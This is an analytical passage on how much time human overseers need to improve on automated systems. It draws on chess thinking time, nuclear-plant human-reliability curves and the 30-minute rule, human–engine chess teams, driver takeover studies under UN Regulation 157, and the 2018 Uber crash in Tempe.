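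Chess players seem to have some sense of when thinking is worthwhile. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12.5 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They compared the move that the chess program Stockfish picked after a very shallow search with the best move according to a deep search. They used the difference in the chance of winning to estimate the benefit of thinking in that position.

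As this benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, players thought about 0.7 seconds longer in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger among better players, but it was weak, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. A reviewer with ten minutes for twenty decisions could likewise spend less time on the easy ones and more on the hard ones. A fixed limit of 30 seconds per decision would allow the same total time but prevent the reviewer from doing this.

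### Experts who decide at once

The psychologist Gary Klein argued that experienced people often choose well without weighing up alternatives. For a 1986 study, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders about difficult incidents. At more than 80% of the 156 decision points they examined, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognizes a familiar kind of fire, recalls a response that usually works, and imagines carrying it out. If they foresee no problems, they act; otherwise they adjust the plan or try the next one that comes to mind. Because they consider options one at a time, they can make a good decision in seconds.

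In the accumulation model, an expert like this has a much larger d. With d = 1 instead of 0.25, reaching 90% accuracy takes under 2 seconds instead of 26. Expertise would then shorten the time needed but not remove the trade-off between time and accuracy. The interviews with fire commanders can't show whether this is true, because the interviewers had no known right answers to score the commanders' choices against. Chess moves can be scored, and Russek and colleagues cite several studies in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves when they had more time. In one of them, by Moxley and colleagues (2012), players' final choices were better than the moves they had first preferred, on both easy and hard problems.

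Daniel Kahneman, whose research had emphasised the errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when experts' quick judgements deserve trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that these judgements deserve trust only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right.

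An overseer of reliable automation may fail the second condition even after years on the job. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, the overseer has few errors to learn from. They may never find out whether an override was correct, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Experience doing the task by hand helps only if the machine's mistakes resemble problems the overseer used to handle.

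### Diagnosing faults in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have a similar problem, since serious accidents are too rare to provide much practice. They train on simulators instead, and engineers estimate how reliable the operators would be in an accident. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published an influential set of estimates in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Its time-reliability curves give the probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time.

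The handbook has a nominal curve for ordinary use and a more pessimistic screening curve for picking out the actions that need closer study.

| Time for diagnosis | Failure probability, nominal curve | Failure probability, screening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

An analyst first subtracts the time needed to carry out the response from the time available. Suppose a crew has 25 minutes to start emergency cooling, and operating the controls takes 5. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, with a nominal failure probability of 1%. If someone instead has to spend 15 minutes reaching and opening a valve by hand, only 10 minutes are left for diagnosis and the probability rises to 10%.

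These figures are less exact than they look. The handbook puts an uncertainty factor of 10 on the nominal figure for 30 minutes, so the plausible range is from 1 failure in 10,000 to 1 in 100. In *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged that only a few of the handbook's error probabilities had some empirical basis. The rest were the expert judgement of Swain and Guttmann, who drew on decades of work with industrial and military systems.

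The nominal curve also improves faster than steady accumulation would predict. If accuracy follows Φ(d√t) and the failure rate is 10% at 10 minutes, it falls to about 3.5% at 20 minutes and 1.3% at 30. The handbook gives 1% and 0.1%. A crew might do better than the formula because new alarms arrive and colleagues can correct one another. But if the crew members share a mistaken idea, extra time may help very little.

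The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, supported a more empirical method called HCR/ORE, which uses the response times of crews in simulators. It assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution. If T is the median response time and σ measures the spread, then:

P(no response by time t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T)/σ)

For example, if T is 5 minutes and σ is 0.7, about 16% of crews would not have responded after 10 minutes, and about 2% after 20. Analysts can adjust T for the conditions. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) lists adjustments that lengthen T by 44% in a serious emergency and shorten it by 22% for highly experienced operators.

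In 2025, the handbook's curve was still the preferred method for this analysis at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland, although Kancev and Hausherr, who work there, call its treatment of diagnosis an over-simplification. They re-estimated the failure probabilities of 25 operator actions with HCR/ORE, another established method. The change of method lowered one estimate from 1.4% to 0.34% and raised another about twelvefold, from 0.45% to 5.3%. It also lowered the plant's estimated frequency of core damage by about a third.

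Simulator results support some of the handbook's estimates but offer little support for the diagnosis curve. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) examined 4,071 critical tasks from operators' requalification exams. Operators failed 45 of them, or about 1%. A simplified version of the handbook's method predicted about twice as many failures. However, individuals performed these tasks after the diagnosis, so the result does not show how quickly a crew works out what is wrong.

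A later international study at a simulator in Halden, Norway, came closer to testing diagnosis. Fourteen crews had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. When the signs were clear, all but one did so within 20 minutes. When another fault hid the usual radiation signals, only half did so within 25 minutes. The crews spent some of that time following procedures and operating valves, so their results can't be fairly compared directly with the curve. Still, the gap between the two versions suggests that, as in chess, difficulty can matter more than a few extra minutes.

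Newer methods give more weight to difficulty. The SPAR-H worksheet in an NRC training course starts with a 1% chance of failed diagnosis. Barely adequate time multiplies this by 10, but missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50. The NRC's IDHEAS methods go further and treat uncertainty about time separately, so responding too late and misunderstanding the situation are two distinct ways to fail. If their probabilities are 5% and 2% and they are independent, the total chance of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or about 7%. The data on time are still limited. An NRC report on the evidence behind these methods includes only a small part of the data collected on how long tasks take.

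The biggest gap in the HCR/ORE curves for judging oversight is that they count only missing responses. The NRC notes that the method doesn't explicitly cover a wrong diagnosis or the effects of a wrong action, and implicitly assumes that a crew with enough time will get the diagnosis right. In the earlier formula, such a curve can help estimate c, the chance of a correct override, but not w, the chance of a wrong one.

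The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows why w matters. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Within five minutes, the operators had shut down one pump and cut back the flow from the other, because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full. This wrong override contributed to a partial meltdown. Even with more time, the operators were slow to correct their diagnosis, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak.

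### The 30-minute rule

Under many nuclear standards, designers assume that operators will do nothing useful at the start of an accident. Under a 30-minute rule, the safety analysis must show that automatic systems can keep the reactor safe for that long without operator action. Germany adopted this as a design principle. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic protection against faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes. The European Utility Requirements, which electricity companies wrote for new reactors, do not let designers count on action from the control room in the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere in the plant in the first hour. The safety analyses of many older American boiling-water reactors use 10 minutes instead of 30.

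The United States has no single 30-minute rule. The industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which dates from 1984 and had a new edition in 2019, sets criteria for how much time operators need. The NRC can accept a faster response if the plant's owner shows, usually by testing real crews on a simulator, that operators can finish within the available time with a margin. Operator response time matters less in some newer reactors. Westinghouse, for example, designed the AP1000 to keep its core cool for 72 hours after an accident without any operator action.

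These rules in effect set an official crossover point, because they count the crew's contribution as zero before a fixed time. The handbook's figures suggest why 30 minutes might be reasonable. Suppose an automatic safety system fails once in 1,000 times it has to act. On the nominal curve, a crew doing the same job would need 30 minutes for its diagnosis to be equally reliable. On the screening curve, it would need 60 minutes. Versions of the rule are older than the handbook, so regulators didn't derive it this way. The difference between the two curves also shows how much such a calculation depends on expert judgement.

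The rules are also more cautious than a true crossover point. Giving a crew no credit at 15 minutes doesn't mean the crew would do harm, and the operators may still act. They can correct a failure of the automatic systems, but they can also wrongly override a working system, as operators did at Three Mile Island. If a plant needs no help for 30 minutes, the crew has no reason to hurry, but procedures and training still have to stop them from switching off a system that is working correctly.

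## Human and engine teams in chess, from fast games to correspondence

Chess is one of the few activities for which someone has estimated how short the decision time must be before a human stops adding value to a machine. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College wrote that when a person and a computer play as a team with 30 to 60 seconds per move, the "human does not add any value". They expect a similar shortage of time to push armies towards letting machines direct people in fast combat.

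Chess players call teams of a human and an engine centaurs. The engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. The person is in the loop because the team can't move until they enter one, and they normally lose the game if they run out of time.

### The thirty-to-sixty-second claim

The article puts the phrase in quotation marks but gives no source for it and cites no games to support it. The words match a remark by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who coined the term "centaur warfighting". He said on the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023) that "the human does not add any value in chess". But his reason was that engines had become so good that people just got in their way, and he didn't mention time per move.

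The 30-to-60-second condition may come from Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, which *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) cites for the centaur idea. It may also go back to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* helped make centaur chess famous. Nobody seems to have published a set of games that tests the condition.

Scharre had earlier taken a different view, writing in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that human–machine teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat too. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, made the same comparison, using centaur chess to promote the Pentagon's "third offset strategy", which relied on people and machines working together (RAND, *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, 2020). Engines improved a great deal between Scharre's two statements. A person might therefore add nothing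 because there is too little time or because the engine is too strong, and the quoted claim doesn't separate these explanations.

### What the person does in a team

The first public match between centaurs took place in León, Spain, in 1998. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had a computer and one hour per game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

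The person's job changed as engines improved. In a book extract included in *Freestyle chess*, Cowen says that engines of the late 1990s calculated well but had serious gaps in their strategy, which a grandmaster could fill. By about 2004 to 2007, the advantage had passed to people who understood how the programs worked. An article on the website of the company Optum describes one of the most successful teams, led by the London engineer Anson Williams. None of its three members considered themselves accomplished chess players. A team's human members had four main tasks.

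One was choosing openings, the first dozen or so moves, which players can study in advance using large databases of past games.

Another task was choosing between engines when they disagreed, which a person might be able to do even if they could never beat either one. In a comment on Aaronson's blog post *We Are the God of the Gaps*, Joseph Conlon explains how this might work with two modern engines. Stockfish searches a very large number of continuations, while Leela relies more on a strategic judgement of the position. Conlon would trust Stockfish in an open position, where tactics over the next ten moves may decide the game, and Leela in a closed one, where slow plans matter more.

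The person could also direct the engines' search by telling them which moves to examine more deeply. David Epstein compares Williams to an executive deciding which of several brilliant advisers to question further. The person also managed the clock, spending more time on the moves that seemed to need it.

Nobody seems to have timed these tasks, but it is possible to work out how a short limit would affect each of them.

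| Task | When it happens | Likely effect of a limit of 45 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing openings | Mostly before the game | Very little |
| Arbitrating between engines | After the engines have searched | Leaves time for a rule of thumb |
| Directing the search | Before the engines' last search | Leaves time for a short extra search |
| Managing the clock | Throughout the game | Leaves little time to save for hard moves |

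Suppose the engines take 15 seconds to produce their first answers, the person takes 10 to compare them and pick a line to explore, and entering the move takes 5. A team with 45 seconds per move then has 15 seconds left to search that line, while a team with 150 seconds has 120. The time per move is about three times as long, but the search that the person directs is eight times as long.

Opening preparation uses no time on the clock, so a team playing at five seconds a move could still benefit from a line that somebody had spent a week preparing. The claim that people add nothing in fast games can therefore only be about what they do during the game. Preparing an opening resembles pre-authorisation in that people do the work in advance.

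### The freestyle tournaments

Freestyle chess lets any combination of people and computers enter as a team. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored its largest events, the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first under the name ZackS. New Savanna (2022), quoting Cowen, gives their chess ratings as 1,685 and 1,395, too low to make them formidable even at a local club. The pair used four commercial engines and beat grandmasters who also had computers.

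Work told this story in 2015, as Freedberg (2015) reported in *Centaur Army*, and *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) drew lessons from it for military AI. But the amateurs' win over grandmasters was a comparison between two kinds of human and engine team. It suggests that chess skill mattered less than skill with computers. A plausible reason is that grandmasters wrongly overrode the engine too often. According to the article on Optum's site, they sometimes believed that they knew better than the machine.

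The tournaments provide some evidence of how teams of humans and engines (centaurs) compare with engines alone, because engines could enter without a human partner. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs won every tournament, although engines were already stronger than any human player. But eight tournaments are a small sample, and the human contribution to the wins varied. For example, the winner of the second tournament, Zorchamp, was built around the chess supercomputer Hydra.

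Many teams also consulted several engines at once. In *Freestyle chess*, Martin Ford noted that IBM's Watson already did something close to this automatically. If so, part of the teams' advantage may have come from having several engines rather than from having a person. A fair test would compare the teams with a simple program that chose between the moves of the same engines, running on the same computers.

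Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he analysed 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. Regan had a later engine, Stockfish 4, examine every position and calculated three measures:

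- the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error per move, meaning how much value the move lost in Stockfish's judgement;
- the same error, scaled to allow for larger errors when one side is already ahead.

The two groups were almost equal in size, so if they were equally good, each would take about half of the top places. On move-matching, the teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly fewer than half.

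A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still have a larger total error if its other moves are worse. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each of the other 35, for a total of 3.5 pawns. An engine that matches on 60 moves but loses 0.08 pawns on each of the other 40 loses a total of 3.2.

Regan traced the error result to one group of engine matches, known as CEGT, which had unusually low errors. The CEGT engines also had more time than the freestyle teams. In a 60-move game, a CEGT engine had an average of three minutes per move, while a team had between 75 seconds and two minutes, because the freestyle time limits ranged from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The teams might have led on all three measures if the engines had been given as little time. But the study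 doesn't adjust for the teams' hardware or the number of engines they used, and either could have improved their results.

Stockfish was also an imperfect judge, because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Cowen had argued that no engine could properly evaluate the best freestyle games, because the teams saw more deeply than a machine alone. This might explain some of the error result, since an engine may mark a deep move as a mistake. But such moves would also fail to match Stockfish's first choice, and the teams did very well on matching. Regan had removed one bias from his earlier version of the study, which used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge when many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka.

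Regan's results suggest that human and engine teams with about one to two minutes per move were roughly level with the best engines of the time, and perhaps somewhat better. This is more modest than the popular story, in which amateurs working with a machine overwhelmed everyone.

### Faster games and stronger engines

Freestyle chess began at a much faster pace, with a blitz tournament that Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer held in August 2004. A blitz player with five minutes for a 60-move game has five seconds per move on average, well below the range in the military claim. The team rankings from such an event cannot show what the people contributed unless the same engines also play alone at the same speed.

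The PAL/CSS games come close to the disputed range. The fastest time limit allows an average of 51 seconds per move in a 100-move game, and teams short of time would have had less near the end. Regan's comparison pools fast and slow moves. Splitting them by the time left on the clock, as Anderson and colleagues did for unaided players, would be an easy way to test the claim.

A little more evidence about stronger engines comes from the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle tournament in which an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur finished third. The result shows that a centaur could no longer count on winning, but one tournament doesn't prove that the centaurs' human members made them worse, because the entrants may have had different engines and computers.

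The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further, arguing in a comment reposted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs* that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade before the person became a liability, and that in the game of Go it lasted a year at best. Gwern also thought the chess era would have ended sooner if the big freestyle tournaments had continued, since they would have exposed the decline. This fits the 2017 result, but the comment includes no comparison of the same engine with and without a person.

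Kasparov has described a smaller role that might remain for humans. As Scharre explained on the U.S. Army War College podcast, Kasparov's "shepherd" picks the right machine for a task and then leaves it to work. The shepherd decides before the clock starts, so having little time per move hardly affects the decision.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how hard it has become to improve on the engines, even with that much time. This suggests that a shortage of time is not the only obstacle.

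Edwards won the title with two more wins than losses. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other reportedly came when an opponent withdrew. Winning margins used to be much larger. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

Until a few years before Edwards wrote, people could still beat engine users by doing research. In one game, he reached a position already analysed in an opening book. The engines of the time rated castling best because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the defender could draw that endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a winning endgame. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart.

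In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards played a new twelfth move that he had prepared before the game. It appeared to lose a piece, and it became clear that the move worked only several moves later. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position in a game and played a different move.

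Both wins were correct overrides that took far longer than a minute. Edwards thinks newer engines with neural networks have removed most such chances, and the main human hope now is to manoeuvre at great length in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force one of Osipov's pawns forward, one square at a time, and then regroup his own pieces for a decisive attack. By his count, forcing the pawn forward one square took 37 moves. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and chess rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards had to try another way, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

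Edwards presents this as play beyond the engines' horizon. But the plan isn't necessarily good just because an engine wouldn't have proposed it, and the result can't show whether it was.

### What a draw can hide

That nearly all games end in draws could mean that people add nothing, or that they add too little to change a result. Chess has only three outcomes, and a player can have a slightly worse position for the whole game and still draw.

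Suppose a person on the team adds a tenth of a pawn to its final advantage on average, and a side needs an advantage of 1.5 pawns to win. The advantage is normally distributed across games, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pawns for weaker engines, which make larger errors, and 0.5 pawns for stronger ones. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| | Weaker engines | Stronger engines |
|---|---|---|
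| Games drawn | 68% | 99.7% |
| Points the person adds per 1,000 games | 16 | 1 |

The person improves the moves by the same amount in both cases, but the effect on the score is about seventeen times smaller with the stronger engines. No correspondence tournament is long enough to detect a difference of one point in 1,000 games.

Draws are therefore poor evidence of whether people improve the moves. In the earlier formula for the value of oversight, the gain from a correct override, G, has shrunk almost to zero, because most positions will be drawn whichever good move the team plays. A contribution that never changes a result is worth nothing to a team that only wants to win, and the game has become a bad test of whether people can still see things that engines miss.

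A better test would use opening positions that favour one side, so that fewer games end in draws, and have each team play both sides. Edwards and his equipment could play against the same equipment with nobody overseeing it. Choosing the opening is one of the person's main contributions, so the test would also need some games in which the teams choose their own.

### Input slips

The clerical error that gave Edwards one of his wins is an example of a person only harming their team. In another comment on Aaronson's post, Gwern noted that even a player who always follows the engine is slightly worse than the engine alone. Centaur players have lost games by clicking on the wrong square while copying the engine's move.

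A slip of this kind counts as a wrong override in the formula, although the person never meant to override anything. Slips are probably more common when time is short, but they also happen when there is plenty of time. Edwards's opponent made one with days to enter a move. The chance of a wrong override therefore never falls to zero.

Even a very low floor can cancel a small benefit. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves and each slip loses a quarter of a point on average, since some slips are harmless. With the weaker engines in the example above, one slip in about 930 moves cancels the person's whole contribution, and with the stronger engines, one in about 16,000 does. A blunder can still lose a drawn position that good moves can hardly improve any more.

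This harm comes more from how the team enters its moves than from human judgement. If the software played the engine's choice automatically unless the person changed it, the person would be on the loop and would not have to copy the engine's moves. They could still make a mistake entering a move when they intervened, but they would have far fewer chances to do so.

### Simulated teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided many of these problems by replacing the person with Maia, a neural network that had learned to imitate human players and played at the level of a strong amateur. They paired Maia with a version of Leela that did not look ahead, which made it about as strong as Maia. When the two programs chose different moves, a third program, the selector, decided which one to play.

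Each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish. The score is the average number of points per game.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with an expert engine as selector, searching one move deep | 0.478 |
| Team with the best expert selector | 0.501 |
| Team with a trained selector | 0.544 |
| Team with a nearly ideal selector | 0.799 |

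Choosing at random between the two moves gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so the gains came from choosing well and not from variety alone. The trained selector learned from game results which partner to trust in which kind of position. It did better than the expert engine, although nobody had taught it the rules of chess and it couldn't see the moves it was choosing between. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert did worse because it judged each move as though an expert, rather than its weaker team, would play the rest of the game. This fits Cowen's view that understanding the programs came to matter more than understanding chess.

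The nearly ideal selector doubled Maia's score, but no person could choose moves the way it did. At each disagreement, it simulated the rest of the game after each move, using the actual opponent's program, and picked the move that led to the better result. Some of its gain therefore came from knowing in advance how the game would go. Its score indicates how much the right choices could improve results, but it is weak evidence of how many of those choices a person could recognise.

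In further experiments, Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and gave it stronger partners and opponents. This is closer to real oversight, where the machine is usually better at the task than the person. With a moderately stronger Leela, both the expert and the trained selector still improved on Leela alone. With the two strongest versions, only the nearly ideal selector did, and it seldom chose Maia's move. The useful interventions were rare and important, which made them hard for a realistic selector to find.

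The simulation has no clock, so it can't give a crossover point in seconds. Its closest equivalent to thinking time is the depth of the expert's search. With the depth raised from 1 to 15, the expert would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but as a selector it improved the team's score by only about 0.02. Extra time may likewise do little for a human overseer who doesn't know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

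### Time per move and engine strength

In the earlier model, less time and a stronger engine both make it harder for a person to help, so their effects are easy to confuse. With 45 seconds per decision, the imagined reviewer from the worked example helps only if the machine errs in more than about 17% of its decisions, but with five minutes that threshold falls to about 1.2%. In chess, the crossover point in seconds is therefore different for each level of engine.

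The evidence covers only some combinations of the two.

| Time per move | Engines of about 2004–2008 | Engines since about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | A blitz tournament, with no known engine-only comparison | None known |
| One to three minutes | Eight tournaments and Regan's study, with mixed results | None known |
| Days | No known engine-only comparison | Almost all draws, with no known engine-only comparison |

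The 30-to-60-second claim belongs in the top row, which has the least evidence. The claim is plausible for modern engines, though it may be just as true for them at three minutes, and it is a guess for the engines of 2005.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less explored subjects.

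The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the old engines still work. The same people could team up with a 2005 engine and with a current one, each time playing against that same engine alone on an identical computer, at time limits from ten seconds to ten minutes a move. The results with the 2005 engine would be more informative, because fewer of those games would end in draws.

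## Taking back control in seconds: cars and aircraft

A driver whose car has been driving itself may be reading a newspaper with both hands off the wheel, unlike a chess player, who is already looking at the board when it is time to move. The driver has to look up, take hold of the controls and work out what is happening on the road before giving any useful help. Takeover time is how long a person who was not controlling a system needs to resume control, and it uses up some of the time available to act.

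This delay matters most when time is short. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to retake the controls and then gathers evidence as quickly as someone who was driving all along. In the earlier model of accumulating evidence, accuracy after t seconds was Φ(d√t). The returning driver's accuracy is Φ(d√(t − 3)), because no evidence accumulates in the first three seconds. The table uses d = 1.

| Available time | Accuracy if already driving | Accuracy if returning |
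|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 96% | 50% |
| 4 seconds | 98% | 84% |
| 6 seconds | 99% | 96% |
| 12 seconds | 99.97% | 99.87% |

With twelve seconds, the cost is barely noticeable. With four, it causes about one extra error in every seven decisions.

How well drivers take back control also depends on what they were doing beforehand. Under partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but drivers must watch the road. Under conditional automation, or level 3, drivers may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

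### Measured takeover times

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and they received a warning to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. A smaller group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

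Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds after 3.10. The seven-second group used about half of the extra two seconds to react, which left the other half for the manoeuvre. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

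The distracted drivers also braked and swerved much harder than the manual drivers, with peak accelerations more than twice as high when given five seconds and about three times as high when given seven. Even the distracted drivers with seven seconds manoeuvred more violently than the manual drivers with five, although they had slightly more time left once they had reacted. Being out of the task therefore seems to impair drivers more than the lost time alone would explain. The evidence that two more seconds help is weaker, because the difference in acceleration between the two distracted groups was not statistically significant.

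*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

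Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra time to check the mirrors and settle into position. A short takeover time can therefore reflect a dangerous situation rather than a skilled driver. The averages leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators.

Drivers who face no emergency can take far longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control on an ordinary motorway while reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those reading were slower and more variable. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that allowing only about seven seconds for routine handovers could make drivers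 swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily.

Drivers seem to take over somewhat faster on real roads than in simulators. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator drivers with 12 people using Tesla's Autopilot on British motorways. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, where the slowest response took 15.41 seconds. The road drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them, so ordinary owners might be slower. Practice probably shortens takeover times too. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people took over in real rush-hour traffic near San Francisco, and their times fell with experience.

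### Touching the wheel and driving well

Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, which a driver can do without knowing what is in the next lane. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath also timed the later steps, in a simulator with 60 drivers, some of whom were playing Tetris on a tablet when the request to take over came. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed 37 drivers for a minute after the automation switched off.

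| What the driver has done | Time after the request or switch-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Checked the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Stabilised the car's position in its lane | 35–40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

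Kuehn and colleagues report the times by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had taken each step, so their figures are much higher than Zhang and colleagues' averages. They are also more useful for safety, since designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Many of these drivers controlled the car for several seconds before checking their speed or the traffic behind them.

Giving drivers longer to take back control seems to improve how they drive afterwards. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) compared handovers of 5 and 50 seconds in a study of 16 drivers. After the longer handover, drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of the situation.

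Recordings of everyday driving also suggest that the moments after a takeover can be risky. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers from level 2 systems in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They measured time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the low point came on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

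This doesn't prove that the drivers made things worse. Many probably took over because the gap was closing, and the recordings don't show how the machine would have done alone.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, sets safety requirements for level 3 cars on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited automated driving to 60 km/h, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raises the limit to 130 km/h. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually slowing to a stop.

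Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before it begins this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in that time. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, ten seconds was enough for most of the distracted drivers to switch off the automation, but not for all of them to check the mirror and speedometer. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed much longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily.

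*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds recommendations to give drivers between 5 and 15 seconds' warning before they must take control. On average, these allowed 2.65 seconds for taking over and another 6 as a buffer. Liang and colleagues argue that too much warning can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They prefer a warning time that adapts to the driver and the road.

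The regulation depends only partly on the driver responding within ten seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. The driver handles problems that can wait, such as an approaching motorway exit or missing lane markings. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself, which is usually safer than continuing.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's test cars divided the work in almost the opposite way, with the computer driving and an operator behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

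*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash. The car's radar detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

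The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent a collision, even though hard braking would still have reduced the speed of impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such cases.

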